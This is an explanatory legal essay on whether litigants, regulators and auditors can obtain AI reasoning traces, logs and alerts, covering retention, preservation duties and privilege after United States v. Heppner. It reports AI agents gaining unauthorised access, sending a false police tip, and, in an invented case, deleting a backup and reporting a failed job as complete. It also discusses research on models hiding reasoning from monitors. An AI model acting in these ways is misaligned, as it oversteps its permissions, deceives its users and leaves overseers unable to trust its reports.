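# Legal privilege, trade secrecy and auditors' access to AI reasoning

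## What is withheld, who asks for it and on what grounds it is refused

Legal privilege, trade secrecy and contractual confidentiality are the main legal grounds on which a company may withhold internal records from outsiders or limit how outsiders use them. All three long predate AI, but they now bear on a new kind of record, the reasoning trace. This trace, also called the chain of thought, is the working text an AI model writes before it answers or acts. The model's developer usually holds the trace and seldom shows it to anyone. A person who wants to know why an AI system did what it did therefore has to ask the developer, which may refuse.

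Events in 2026 gave people strong reasons to ask for AI companies' records. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by operating other software) spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Agents built by Anthropic, another AI developer, ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Accountability suffers in much the same way when nobody outside the company can get an AI's records.

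### The records and what each can show

Developers train current models to write out their working before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need this text for long reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text they produce. An intermediate result cannot travel back down the stack, so when a chain of steps is too long for one pass, the model has to write results out and read them again, using the text as working memory.

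A trace can show how the model interpreted its instructions, which options it weighed and whether it noticed a warning. Models that misbehave in tests often write down their reasons. Korbak and colleagues give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a dispute over the payment, that line would be evidence that a hostile web page caused the transfer, rather than anything the customer had typed.

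Customers mostly see a reasoning summary instead, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of technical documentation, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's recent models provide it only on request. Each response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer cannot read this copy, but the customer's software sends it back unchanged at the next step so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and continue. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI withholds the raw text and provides summaries on request. OpenAI also reports how many tokens (word fragments) of reasoning the model produced, which shows the customer roughly how long the withheld text is.

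A summary offered as evidence is one model's account of another model's text. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a reader without the trace cannot check what was left out. Asking the model afterwards helps little. Several Anthropic models may refuse a request to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes experiments with follow-up questions, in which researchers learned less from the models' replies than from the reasoning the models wrote while preparing them.

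An agent log is the stored record of a whole task: the inputs, the reasoning if the developer keeps it, the tool calls (commands the agent sends to other software) and the outputs. Tool calls are the best evidence of what happened. A timestamped delete command needs little interpretation, though it doesn't show why the agent sent it. Jordan Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight, which works where the harmful act is plainly incriminating but is not enough by itself. When several agents share a task, the messages between them also matter. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats those messages as something separate to inspect, alongside actions, traces and activations.

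Activations are the numbers a model's network computes at each step. They appeal to auditors because they exist even when the model writes nothing down, but nobody can read them directly. An auditor (a person or body outside the developer that checks a system or a safety claim) would need white-box access, which covers the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and tools to identify a given concept in the numbers. Taylor reports that developers have begun to use the simplest of these tools in their products, while the more ambitious ones remain experimental.

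Two further kinds of record concern the company more than the model. The first is monitoring alerts, which show what the company was warned about and when. Developers commonly use a second AI model to monitor the first by reading its actions and reasoning text, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what such a monitor should catch, including mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The second kind is the company's own documents, such as emails, incident reviews, test results and the "model cards" that developers publish with a release. These can show what staff knew about a risk before they accepted it. In its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI concedes a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor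 can follow the model's reasoning. A litigant would want the test data and internal discussion behind a statement like that.

### How far to trust a trace

A trace is useful but incomplete evidence of how a model reached a decision. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why relevant reasoning might appear in it. On hard tasks, the model has to write its steps down to finish the task. On easier tasks, it may only tend to write them down, and that tendency can fail without any outward sign.

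In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested whether reasoning traces reveal the information that models use. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue that gave away the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue, and the researchers checked whether the trace showed this. They wrote 131 clues, from trivial ones to puzzles that the model could not solve without written working. The traces often left out trivial clues. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written working, the researchers found three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps. They also built an automatic detector that read only the question, the trace and the answer. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly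 flagged about 4% of those that did not.

METR advises reading a trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. In one of its invented examples, a model is given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The stated source is false, but the arithmetic is real, and any reader can tell from it where the answer came from. A judge or an auditor could likewise rely on the steps in such a trace and discount the explanation.

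That finding rests on models from 2025 and on tasks they could not do without writing out their reasoning. Newer models need to write for fewer tasks. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

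OpenAI's researchers had also become less comfortable about monitorability by November 2026. In December 2025 the company ran 24 test environments and found most leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Reading traces worked better than reading actions and outputs in almost every setting, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. The company's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), reports that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. Wang and colleagues grant that these are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they grow. AISI reached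 a similar result from its own pre-release testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, finds that many of the properties that make an agent monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems a reader can have with a trace. Information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the reader cannot follow. Expert help can solve the second problem but not the first. Some gaps are harmless. For example, a model may multiply long numbers without noting that two times two is four, which the reader already knows.

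Traces are therefore more useful for showing that an agent had a bad aim than for ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will delete a backup so that nobody notices an earlier error, the trace is strong evidence against it. A trace with no such statement is weak evidence that the agent had no such aim, and this evidence gets weaker with newer models. Either way, the reader should compare the trace with the log of actions.

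Korbak and colleagues also raise a worry that a developer could fairly cite against disclosure. If users routinely saw traces, developers would be under pressure to train them to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and that training could ruin the traces as evidence of what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. The worry seems strongest against showing traces to everyone by default, and much weaker against letting one expert inspect one trace after an accident. It still has some force there, because a company that expects to lose lawsuits over its traces has some reason to make them bland.

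### Who asks, and with what force

A litigant has the strongest claim, but only once there is a lawsuit. In the United States, each side must then give the other relevant evidence, a stage called discovery. Requests must concern a claim or defence in the case, and the burden of meeting them must be proportionate to what is at stake. A party can also subpoena people outside the suit, who must then produce documents or testify, or face penalties. If the injured customer has sued the business that ran an agent, but a separate developer holds the trace, the customer could use a subpoena to seek it.

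Many regulatory agencies can demand documents before any lawsuit, while they are still deciding whether anyone has broken the law. They can demand only what their governing statute allows, and most US federal agencies must go to court to enforce a demand that a company ignores.

A hired auditor has only the access that the contract grants. The developer usually drafts the terms and often pays the fee. An auditor who is refused a reasoning trace can complain, qualify the findings or withdraw. Experiments have measured how much trace access adds to an audit, and auditors can cite the results when negotiating, but the results give them no right to the trace.

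The public, including journalists and independent researchers, has the least access. Curiosity, however well founded, does not entitle anyone to a private company's records. The public sees only what developers choose to publish, what statutes require them to publish, and what becomes available through court files or records held by government.

### The grounds of refusal

Attorney-client privilege is the US rule that protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made to obtain or give legal advice. When the client is a company, the privilege belongs to the company, not to the employee who wrote the message. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who tells the company's lawyer that an alert went off at midnight must still say when it went off if asked under oath. A party that withholds documents on this ground in discovery normally has to supply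 a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and reason for being withheld in enough detail for the other side to dispute the claim. The holder can also lose the privilege by its own conduct, such as showing the document to an outsider, which lawyers call waiver. Europe's counterpart, legal professional privilege, has a different scope and does not cover advice from in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations.

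Work product is material that a party or its representatives, including lawyers, consultants and investigators, prepare because they expect litigation. The protection is broader than privilege because it does not depend on a communication with a lawyer, but it is also weaker. The other side can obtain factual work product if it shows a substantial need and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and legal theories far more strongly. The rule generally does not cover records that a company would have made even if it had not expected litigation.

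A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law developed mainly to stop employees and rivals from stealing such information, and developers now invoke it against people who want to inspect a model's reasoning traces. They argue that a competitor could use the traces to learn how the model works or to train a rival model. This argument does not settle whether a given trace qualifies as a trade secret, and the answer may vary from trace to trace.

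Contractual confidentiality comes from a promise, such as a non-disclosure agreement, a customer's terms of service or the terms of an audit, and binds the people who made it. It does not by itself defeat a subpoena, though many contracts require the recipient to warn the other party before complying. It can be the most effective of the four barriers against a hired auditor, because the document that grants the auditor access also requires the auditor to keep the findings confidential.

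Anyone refused a record needs to know whether the refusal rests on privilege or trade secrecy, because privilege can keep the record out of the case altogether and trade secrecy rarely does. A developer with a plausible claim to both therefore has good reason to lead with privilege. A judge who doubts a privilege claim may read the document privately (in camera review), but if the claim holds, the judge must decide the case without it. US courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and where the evidence is relevant and necessary, the parties usually argue over the conditions of access. The judge sets these in a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. An order might let two outside experts read a trace on an offline computer at the developer's office, with no copies and no use beyond the lawsuit.

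### An invented incident

The following case is invented, and so is the company in it. Larkfield builds an AI agent that tidies business databases. A freight broker hires the agent to merge duplicate entries in its shipping records. Overnight the agent deletes 40,000 records that were not duplicates, then deletes the backup, and reports the job as complete. The broker finds out in the morning, loses a week's business and threatens to sue. Six records matter:

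1. The raw trace, which the agent wrote for itself during the job.
2. The reasoning summary, which the broker's staff saw on their screen. It mentions "removing redundant entries" and nothing about a backup.
3. The monitoring alerts. Larkfield's monitor flagged two of the agent's commands during the night, and nobody looked at the alerts until morning.
4. A chat between a Larkfield engineer and a public AI assistant. The engineer, acting alone and before speaking to any lawyer, described the incident and asked whether the company could be liable.
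5. An AI analysis of the incident. Larkfield's lawyer asked for it after the broker's threat, to judge how a lawsuit might go.
6. A red-team report, in which outside specialists attack the agent on purpose to find its weaknesses. Larkfield's outside law firm commissioned it, and Larkfield's engineers later used it to repair the product.

At the start, the broker has only the summary. It does not know that the alerts, chat, analysis or report exist, and it cannot tell whether Larkfield kept the trace.

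## Establishing whether the reasoning was recorded and kept

In the first letter to Larkfield, the broker should ask whether the trace still exists and demand that Larkfield keep it. Arguments about privilege and trade secrecy can take months, while AI developers delete much of what they store within 30 to 90 days. If Larkfield never stored the trace, or deleted it on schedule before anyone foresaw a lawsuit, it has nothing to hand over and needs no legal ground for refusing.

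Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that retention and logging were among the recurring disputes. They also point out that once a developer updates or retires a model, outsiders cannot test the version that caused the harm.

### What developers store

If Larkfield runs its agent on its own model, it controls all the records. If it rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, then Larkfield, the broker, the model's developer and a cloud company that hosts the model may each hold records of a single job.

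The retention periods below come from the developers' documentation: OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models, and Google's abuse-monitoring terms for cloud customers. An API connects a customer's software to the developer's model.

| Service | What the company keeps | How long | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
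| OpenAI API, abuse monitoring | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Responses API | The stored response | At least 30 days by default | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents and conversations | The saved state of the task | Until the customer deletes it | OpenAI |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic, or the cloud host |
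| Anthropic Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them | Anthropic |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | Google |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts flagged as suspicious | Up to 90 days | Google |

For its other models, Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default, yet it calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting for a customer's workspace. So a litigant should ask which setting applied on the night in question.

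None of these descriptions mentions the raw trace. OpenAI's abuse logs may contain "prompts and responses", but it is unclear whether that includes the reasoning between the two. How the products work is better evidence. When a customer lets OpenAI store a response, a later request can refer back to it, and recent models can use the earlier reasoning in the new answer. OpenAI must therefore keep that reasoning in some usable form for as long as later requests can draw on it.

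Customers with confidential data often arrange zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or responses after answering. For these customers, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, much as Anthropic does on every account. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the company's version as an encrypted representation of the model's "internal thought process". Under zero retention, the only surviving copy of a trace may be an encrypted block in the files of a customer who cannot read it. McCanna, a blogger, inspected the session logs on his own computer and found a 600-character signature where he had expected Claude's reasoning.

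Such a block is still worth keeping, because the developer's servers can decrypt it. On Anthropic's newest models, the servers will decrypt a block only for the account that created it or a linked account, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Larkfield may therefore make its own evidence unusable if it closes its account.

Zero retention also has exceptions, so a company that cites it has not fully answered the request. It does not cover OpenAI's agent service or Anthropic's Managed Agents, which both store the session. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for zero-retention customers, which matters to anyone looking for alerts. The customer's own systems may hold more than the developer does. Anthropic's compliance service for businesses stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default. Google's *Data logging and sharing*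 describes logs that belong to the customer's own project and are separate from Google's abuse logs. Google turns these project logs on by default for one of its interfaces, and they expire after 55 days unless the customer changes the setting.

Developers are now moving more of these records to their customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since June 2026 the company has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Banks and other regulated businesses found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which the monitoring data can be stored in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and the alerts go to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier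 models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. A subpoena to the developer would then produce very little, so the litigant would have to seek the records from the business that ran the agent.

### The American duty to preserve

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. Larkfield's duty began no later than the broker's threat. The broker can argue that it began earlier that morning, when Larkfield's staff read the alerts and could see what the agent had done. Once the duty began, Larkfield had to suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records under its control. The duty does not require Larkfield to have recorded the trace in the first place.

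Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the consequences when a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and they cannot be restored or replaced. A reasoning summary seems a poor replacement for the full trace, but an encrypted block would be a good one if the developer can still decrypt it.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as allowing both sides to present evidence about the deletion. Harsher sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross negligence isn't enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost record was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour. If Larkfield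 left a 30-day deletion schedule running after the threat, it would probably face the milder measures. If it shortened the schedule the day after the threat, the broker would have a credible argument that Larkfield intended to destroy the record.

The rule binds only parties to the lawsuit. A company that merely supplied the model generally has no duty to preserve anything until it receives a subpoena, and the broker usually cannot issue one before filing suit. Because the 30-day period has already started, the broker has reason to file early and ask the judge for a preservation order or permission to subpoena the supplier at once.

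### Two disputes over OpenAI's records

Such an order can be broad. In the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve, until further notice, all output log data that it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and ordinary API customers, including chats that users had deleted themselves. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

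OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit and might conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge in June. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve data, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for data created after 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

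The broker can cite the order to show that a court can stop a developer from deleting data on schedule. The order is weaker support for a demand for reasoning, because it covered output logs and did not name traces. But the broker's request is far narrower than the one in the OpenAI case. It concerns one customer's job on one night, so the privacy objection that troubled OpenAI's users has little force. Preserving data does not guarantee that the other side will see it. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) reports that when Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chat logs, the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

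Earlier in the same litigation, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which to search its training data for their articles. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, and the publishers said they could no longer use it to show where their articles appeared. They had to redo about a week of work by experts and lawyers. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional.

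OpenAI denied that it had deleted evidence. It said the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, which removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think that any files were lost. The two accounts differ mainly over who was to blame and how useful the remaining files were. The underlying training data was not at issue. Anyone who inspects records on a developer's machine should agree in advance who may alter the machine and save a copy of the results elsewhere every day.

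### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law will require some companies to create logs before any dispute arises. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the business that uses the system. Other law, especially data protection law, can set a different period in both cases.

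These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed duties include automatic logging, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

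Even after those dates, the Act may not help someone in the broker's position, because tidying shipping records does not appear to be a high-risk use. Article 12 also refers to events without mentioning reasoning, so a provider could plausibly comply by logging inputs, tool calls and outputs while discarding the trace.

### A preservation request

The broker could send Larkfield this letter, which covers the trace, the summary and the monitoring alerts:

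> We expect to bring a claim over the job your agent ran on our shipping database on the night of [date]. Please keep the records below, suspend any automatic deletion that would affect them, and forward this request to every company that stores them for you.
>
> 1. **Model and settings.** The exact model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions you gave the model), the tool definitions, and the reasoning and retention settings in force that night. Please keep this version available for testing, or tell us when you or your supplier will withdraw it.
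> 2. **Trace.** All reasoning from the job, whether readable or encrypted, with the full conversation in its original order. Please do not edit the conversation or close the account that produced it.
> 3. **Summary.** Every reasoning summary and progress update your software showed our staff, with times.
> 4. **Tool calls.** Every command the agent sent, with its time and result, and any files left on temporary machines.
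> 5. **Alerts.** Every warning from your monitor or your model supplier, the classifier results behind it, and when staff received and opened it.
>
> Within seven days, please tell us which of these records exist, who holds each one, when it is due for deletion, and what you have already deleted and when.

The list includes progress updates because some of Anthropic's recent models write short notes between tool calls for the person watching, and in one display setting these look the same as summaries of the model's reasoning. It includes temporary machines because OpenAI deletes the files on the ones it hosts when the session expires. The broker should send a similar letter to the model supplier and keep its own records, including a copy of the damaged database made before anyone repairs it.

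Larkfield's reply may look complete when it isn't. If Larkfield offers "the agent's reasoning", the broker should check whether that means the trace or only the summary. If OpenAI's token count shows several thousand reasoning tokens but the reasoning field is empty, the model produced reasoning that is missing from the file. A count of zero suggests that there was no trace to keep. To check the tool calls, the broker can compare Larkfield's log with the commands recorded by the broker's own database. Any command that appears only in the broker's record suggests that Larkfield's log is incomplete.

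Encrypted blocks may also help show whether a log has been edited. On their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic check whether anyone has changed the conversation before a block, and they reject or drop the block if someone has. An expert could use the original account to resubmit a copy of the log and see whether it passes. The developers built this check to stop rivals from extracting their models' reasoning, so it is an imperfect test for tampering with evidence. With OpenAI's models, for instance, removing a whole message does not by itself trigger it.

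The broker's options may depend on the dates in the reply. If Larkfield deleted the trace before it had reason to expect a claim, Rule 37(e) offers no remedy, and the broker must build its case from the tool calls and alerts. If Larkfield deleted it afterwards, the broker can ask the judge for sanctions.

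## Judging a claim of attorney-client privilege over exchanges with an AI system

Once the broker has sued, it can ask Larkfield for everything its staff wrote about the incident. Suppose Larkfield's privilege log lists a chat between an engineer and a public AI assistant. Larkfield may withhold the chat as privileged only if it proves that the chat meets every part of a test that long predates chatbots.

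In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) stated the test that federal courts in New York use for attorney-client privilege. The communication must be between client and lawyer, the client must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must have been to obtain or give legal advice.

Attorney-client privilege is hard to claim for a chat with an AI assistant because no AI system is a licensed lawyer. The chat might still qualify as a step towards communicating with a lawyer, for example if the client is preparing notes for one or answering questions on a lawyer's instructions. Whether the chat is confidential depends largely on what the AI provider's terms allow it to do with the text. To judge the chat's purpose, a court will consider whose advice the user wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot "can they sue us?" and acts on the answer wanted the chatbot's advice,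 which the privilege does not cover.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, a financial company that later went bankrupt. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defences, covering the facts and the law. His lawyers had not suggested this. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

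Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege on the grounds that he had typed in things they had told him, had created the documents in order to talk to them, and had later given them the contents. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until Judge Rakoff ruled. He ruled for the government from the bench on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier case on the question. In his view, the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of the privilege.

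Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer and that this was enough to defeat the claim. He added that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, in answer to some commentators who had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone.

Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 to conclude that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Under that policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained Claude on them, and reserved the right to pass them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit even without a subpoena. Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as private notes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude.

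Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was perhaps a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He decided that Heppner had not, because Claude disclaims giving legal advice. His evidence was a test by the prosecutors, who had asked Claude whether it could give such advice. The reply began "I'm not a lawyer" and recommended consulting one. This is thin evidence, because it shows how Claude answered a prosecutor's general question, whereas Heppner had come away with reports on his defence strategy.

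Heppner gave the documents to his lawyers afterwards, but that did not make them privileged. Rakoff called it "black-letter law" that a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged when the client sends it to a lawyer. The rule also applies beyond chatbot conversations, so a developer cannot make an existing reasoning trace or monitoring alert privileged by forwarding it to the legal department.

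In a footnote, Rakoff added that even if some of what Heppner typed in had been privileged because it came from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This part of the ruling may harm companies most, because an employee who pastes a lawyer's email into a public chatbot to get a plain-English version could lose the protection for what the lawyer wrote. Rakoff also rejected Heppner's separate claim that the documents were work product.

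### Whether using an AI provider gives up confidentiality

The ruling depends more on confidentiality than Rakoff's remark that Claude is not a lawyer suggests. If Heppner had written the same reports on paper, meaning to show them to his lawyers, the privilege might well have covered them, even though no lawyer was involved in the writing. In *United States v. DeFonte* (2006), which Rakoff cited, the federal appeals court for New York indicated that a client's outline of what to discuss with a lawyer can be privileged. The harder question is whether Heppner disclosed his notes to an outsider by using Claude.

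Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argue that using Claude did not waive privilege. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) set out this argument in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* before disputing it. McCormack and Klapper would ask first whether the information was privileged and then whether using the tool waived the privilege. They say that telling an outsider waives privilege because that person might testify, have to hand the material over, or choose to reveal it, and they argue that Claude can do none of these things. They also point out that lawyers have long used cloud services whose operators can technically read the files, and that the American Bar Association does not treat that ability as disclosure.

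Langan and colleagues accept that AI providers' terms resemble those of ordinary cloud services, but they think training on users' chats makes a difference. Anthropic may do this unless users opt out, and researchers have repeatedly induced language models to reproduce passages from their training data. An unusual combination of names and events from a chat could, at least in theory, appear in an answer to a stranger. Langan and colleagues concede that this risk might be small enough to count as reasonable.

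Both sides focus on the model, but the company that runs it is the more obvious outsider. Anthropic's employees can testify, a court can order Anthropic to produce what it has stored, and its policy allows it to disclose some data voluntarily. McCormack and Klapper's own test therefore seems to count against their position. But the same test would also count against privilege for email, since email providers have employees and receive court orders too, and it is generally accepted that emailing a lawyer does not give up the privilege.

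Rakoff's remaining point is that the provider is free to train on the text and to disclose it voluntarily. If the user has switched training off and the provider has promised not to disclose, his reasoning on confidentiality is much weaker. Rakoff did not address that situation. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that he did not discuss whether Heppner had opted out of training, how prominent the terms were, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever review the text.

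### Later rulings and the planned appeal

Several courts have since protected AI chats, and some lawyers now describe *Heppner* as an outlier. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) lists four such civil rulings: *Warner* in Michigan, *Morgan* in Colorado, *Tate* in Texas and *Assini* in New York. All four concern work product, and none of the judges held that attorney-client privilege covers a chat with an AI system. In every case except *Tate*, the person using the AI had no lawyer.

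*Assini v Hayward* (2026) is still relevant to confidentiality. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena. She was persuaded by the reasoning in *Morgan* that people can reasonably expect "some privacy and confidentiality" from these tools, even though they know that a company stores what they type. That is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's view of what users can expect.

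Fischer might not have found Recchio's chats privileged even if Recchio had had a lawyer. A party normally waives work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose because, as Mukhi and colleagues note, disclosure to someone who is not an opponent can be enough. A judge could therefore agree with Fischer and still hold that a client gave up the privilege by using a public chatbot.

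Lee and colleagues also maintain that all four courts distinguished *Heppner* on its facts, so the rulings do not really conflict. That cannot be right about *Warner*, which came out on the same day as Rakoff's bench ruling and a week before his written reasons. It also understates *Tate*, because the law firm Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the Texas judge disagreed with *Heppner*. At least one other criminal case, *United States v. Zhuo*, from northern New York in April 2026, sides with Rakoff. Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Privilege*, reports that the court suggested privilege did not cover the associated legal advice.

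An appeals court may eventually review *Heppner*, but probably not soon. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025), records that on 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Heppner of fraud and of making false statements to auditors. His sentencing was due on 21 October, but *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the court postponed it without setting a new date. Heppner has hired new lawyers and reportedly plans to appeal, which a federal defendant can normally do only after sentencing. Even then, the appeal judges might not review the ruling on the AI documents, particularly if it made no difference to the verdict.

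Rakoff's opinion in *Heppner* binds no other judge. The broker's claim against Larkfield would probably rest on state law, such as breach of contract, and state law would then also govern attorney-client privilege, even in federal court. The broker can cite *Heppner* for its reasoning, but should look first for rulings from the state whose law applies.

### An AI system as the lawyer's agent

Rakoff left open one way for a client to keep the privilege while using an AI system. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision of the federal appeals court for New York.

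Louis Kovel, an accountant at a firm of tax lawyers, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client's affairs. The trial judge held him in contempt, ruling that the privilege could not extend to an accountant. The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that a client who speaks no English can talk to a lawyer through an interpreter without losing the privilege, and that complicated accounts can be a foreign language to a lawyer too. But the court limited the privilege to cases where the client wants the lawyer's legal advice, rather than accounting work or the accountant's own advice.

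The same court later applied that limit strictly. In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), it refused to protect a memorandum by a company's regular accountants, because the company had too little paperwork to show that the accountants wrote it for the company's lawyer and not as part of their usual work. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), it refused to protect a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, because the banker had given the lawyer new information about a transaction instead of helping the lawyer understand what the client had said, as an interpreter would.

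None of the 2026 rulings described above decides whether an AI system can fill Kovel's role. A law firm's own tool has the best chance of doing so. Suppose Larkfield's outside lawyer asks the engineer to enter an account of the incident into the firm's AI system, which arranges it into a chronology that the lawyer needs to give advice. The engineer is then communicating with the lawyer through the tool. If the firm's contract also bars the provider from training on the text or disclosing it, the broker will find it hard to argue that the exchange wasn't confidential. Mukhi and colleagues think courts should readily distinguish a closed system like this from the public tools in the early cases.

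The claim gets weaker if the system does more than organise what the engineer types. If it tells the engineer that Larkfield is probably liable, the broker can argue that the advice came from the AI system and not from the lawyer. The broker can also cite *Ackert*, because the system has added information that the client never had. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) warns that even counsel's direction to use a tool does not guarantee protection.

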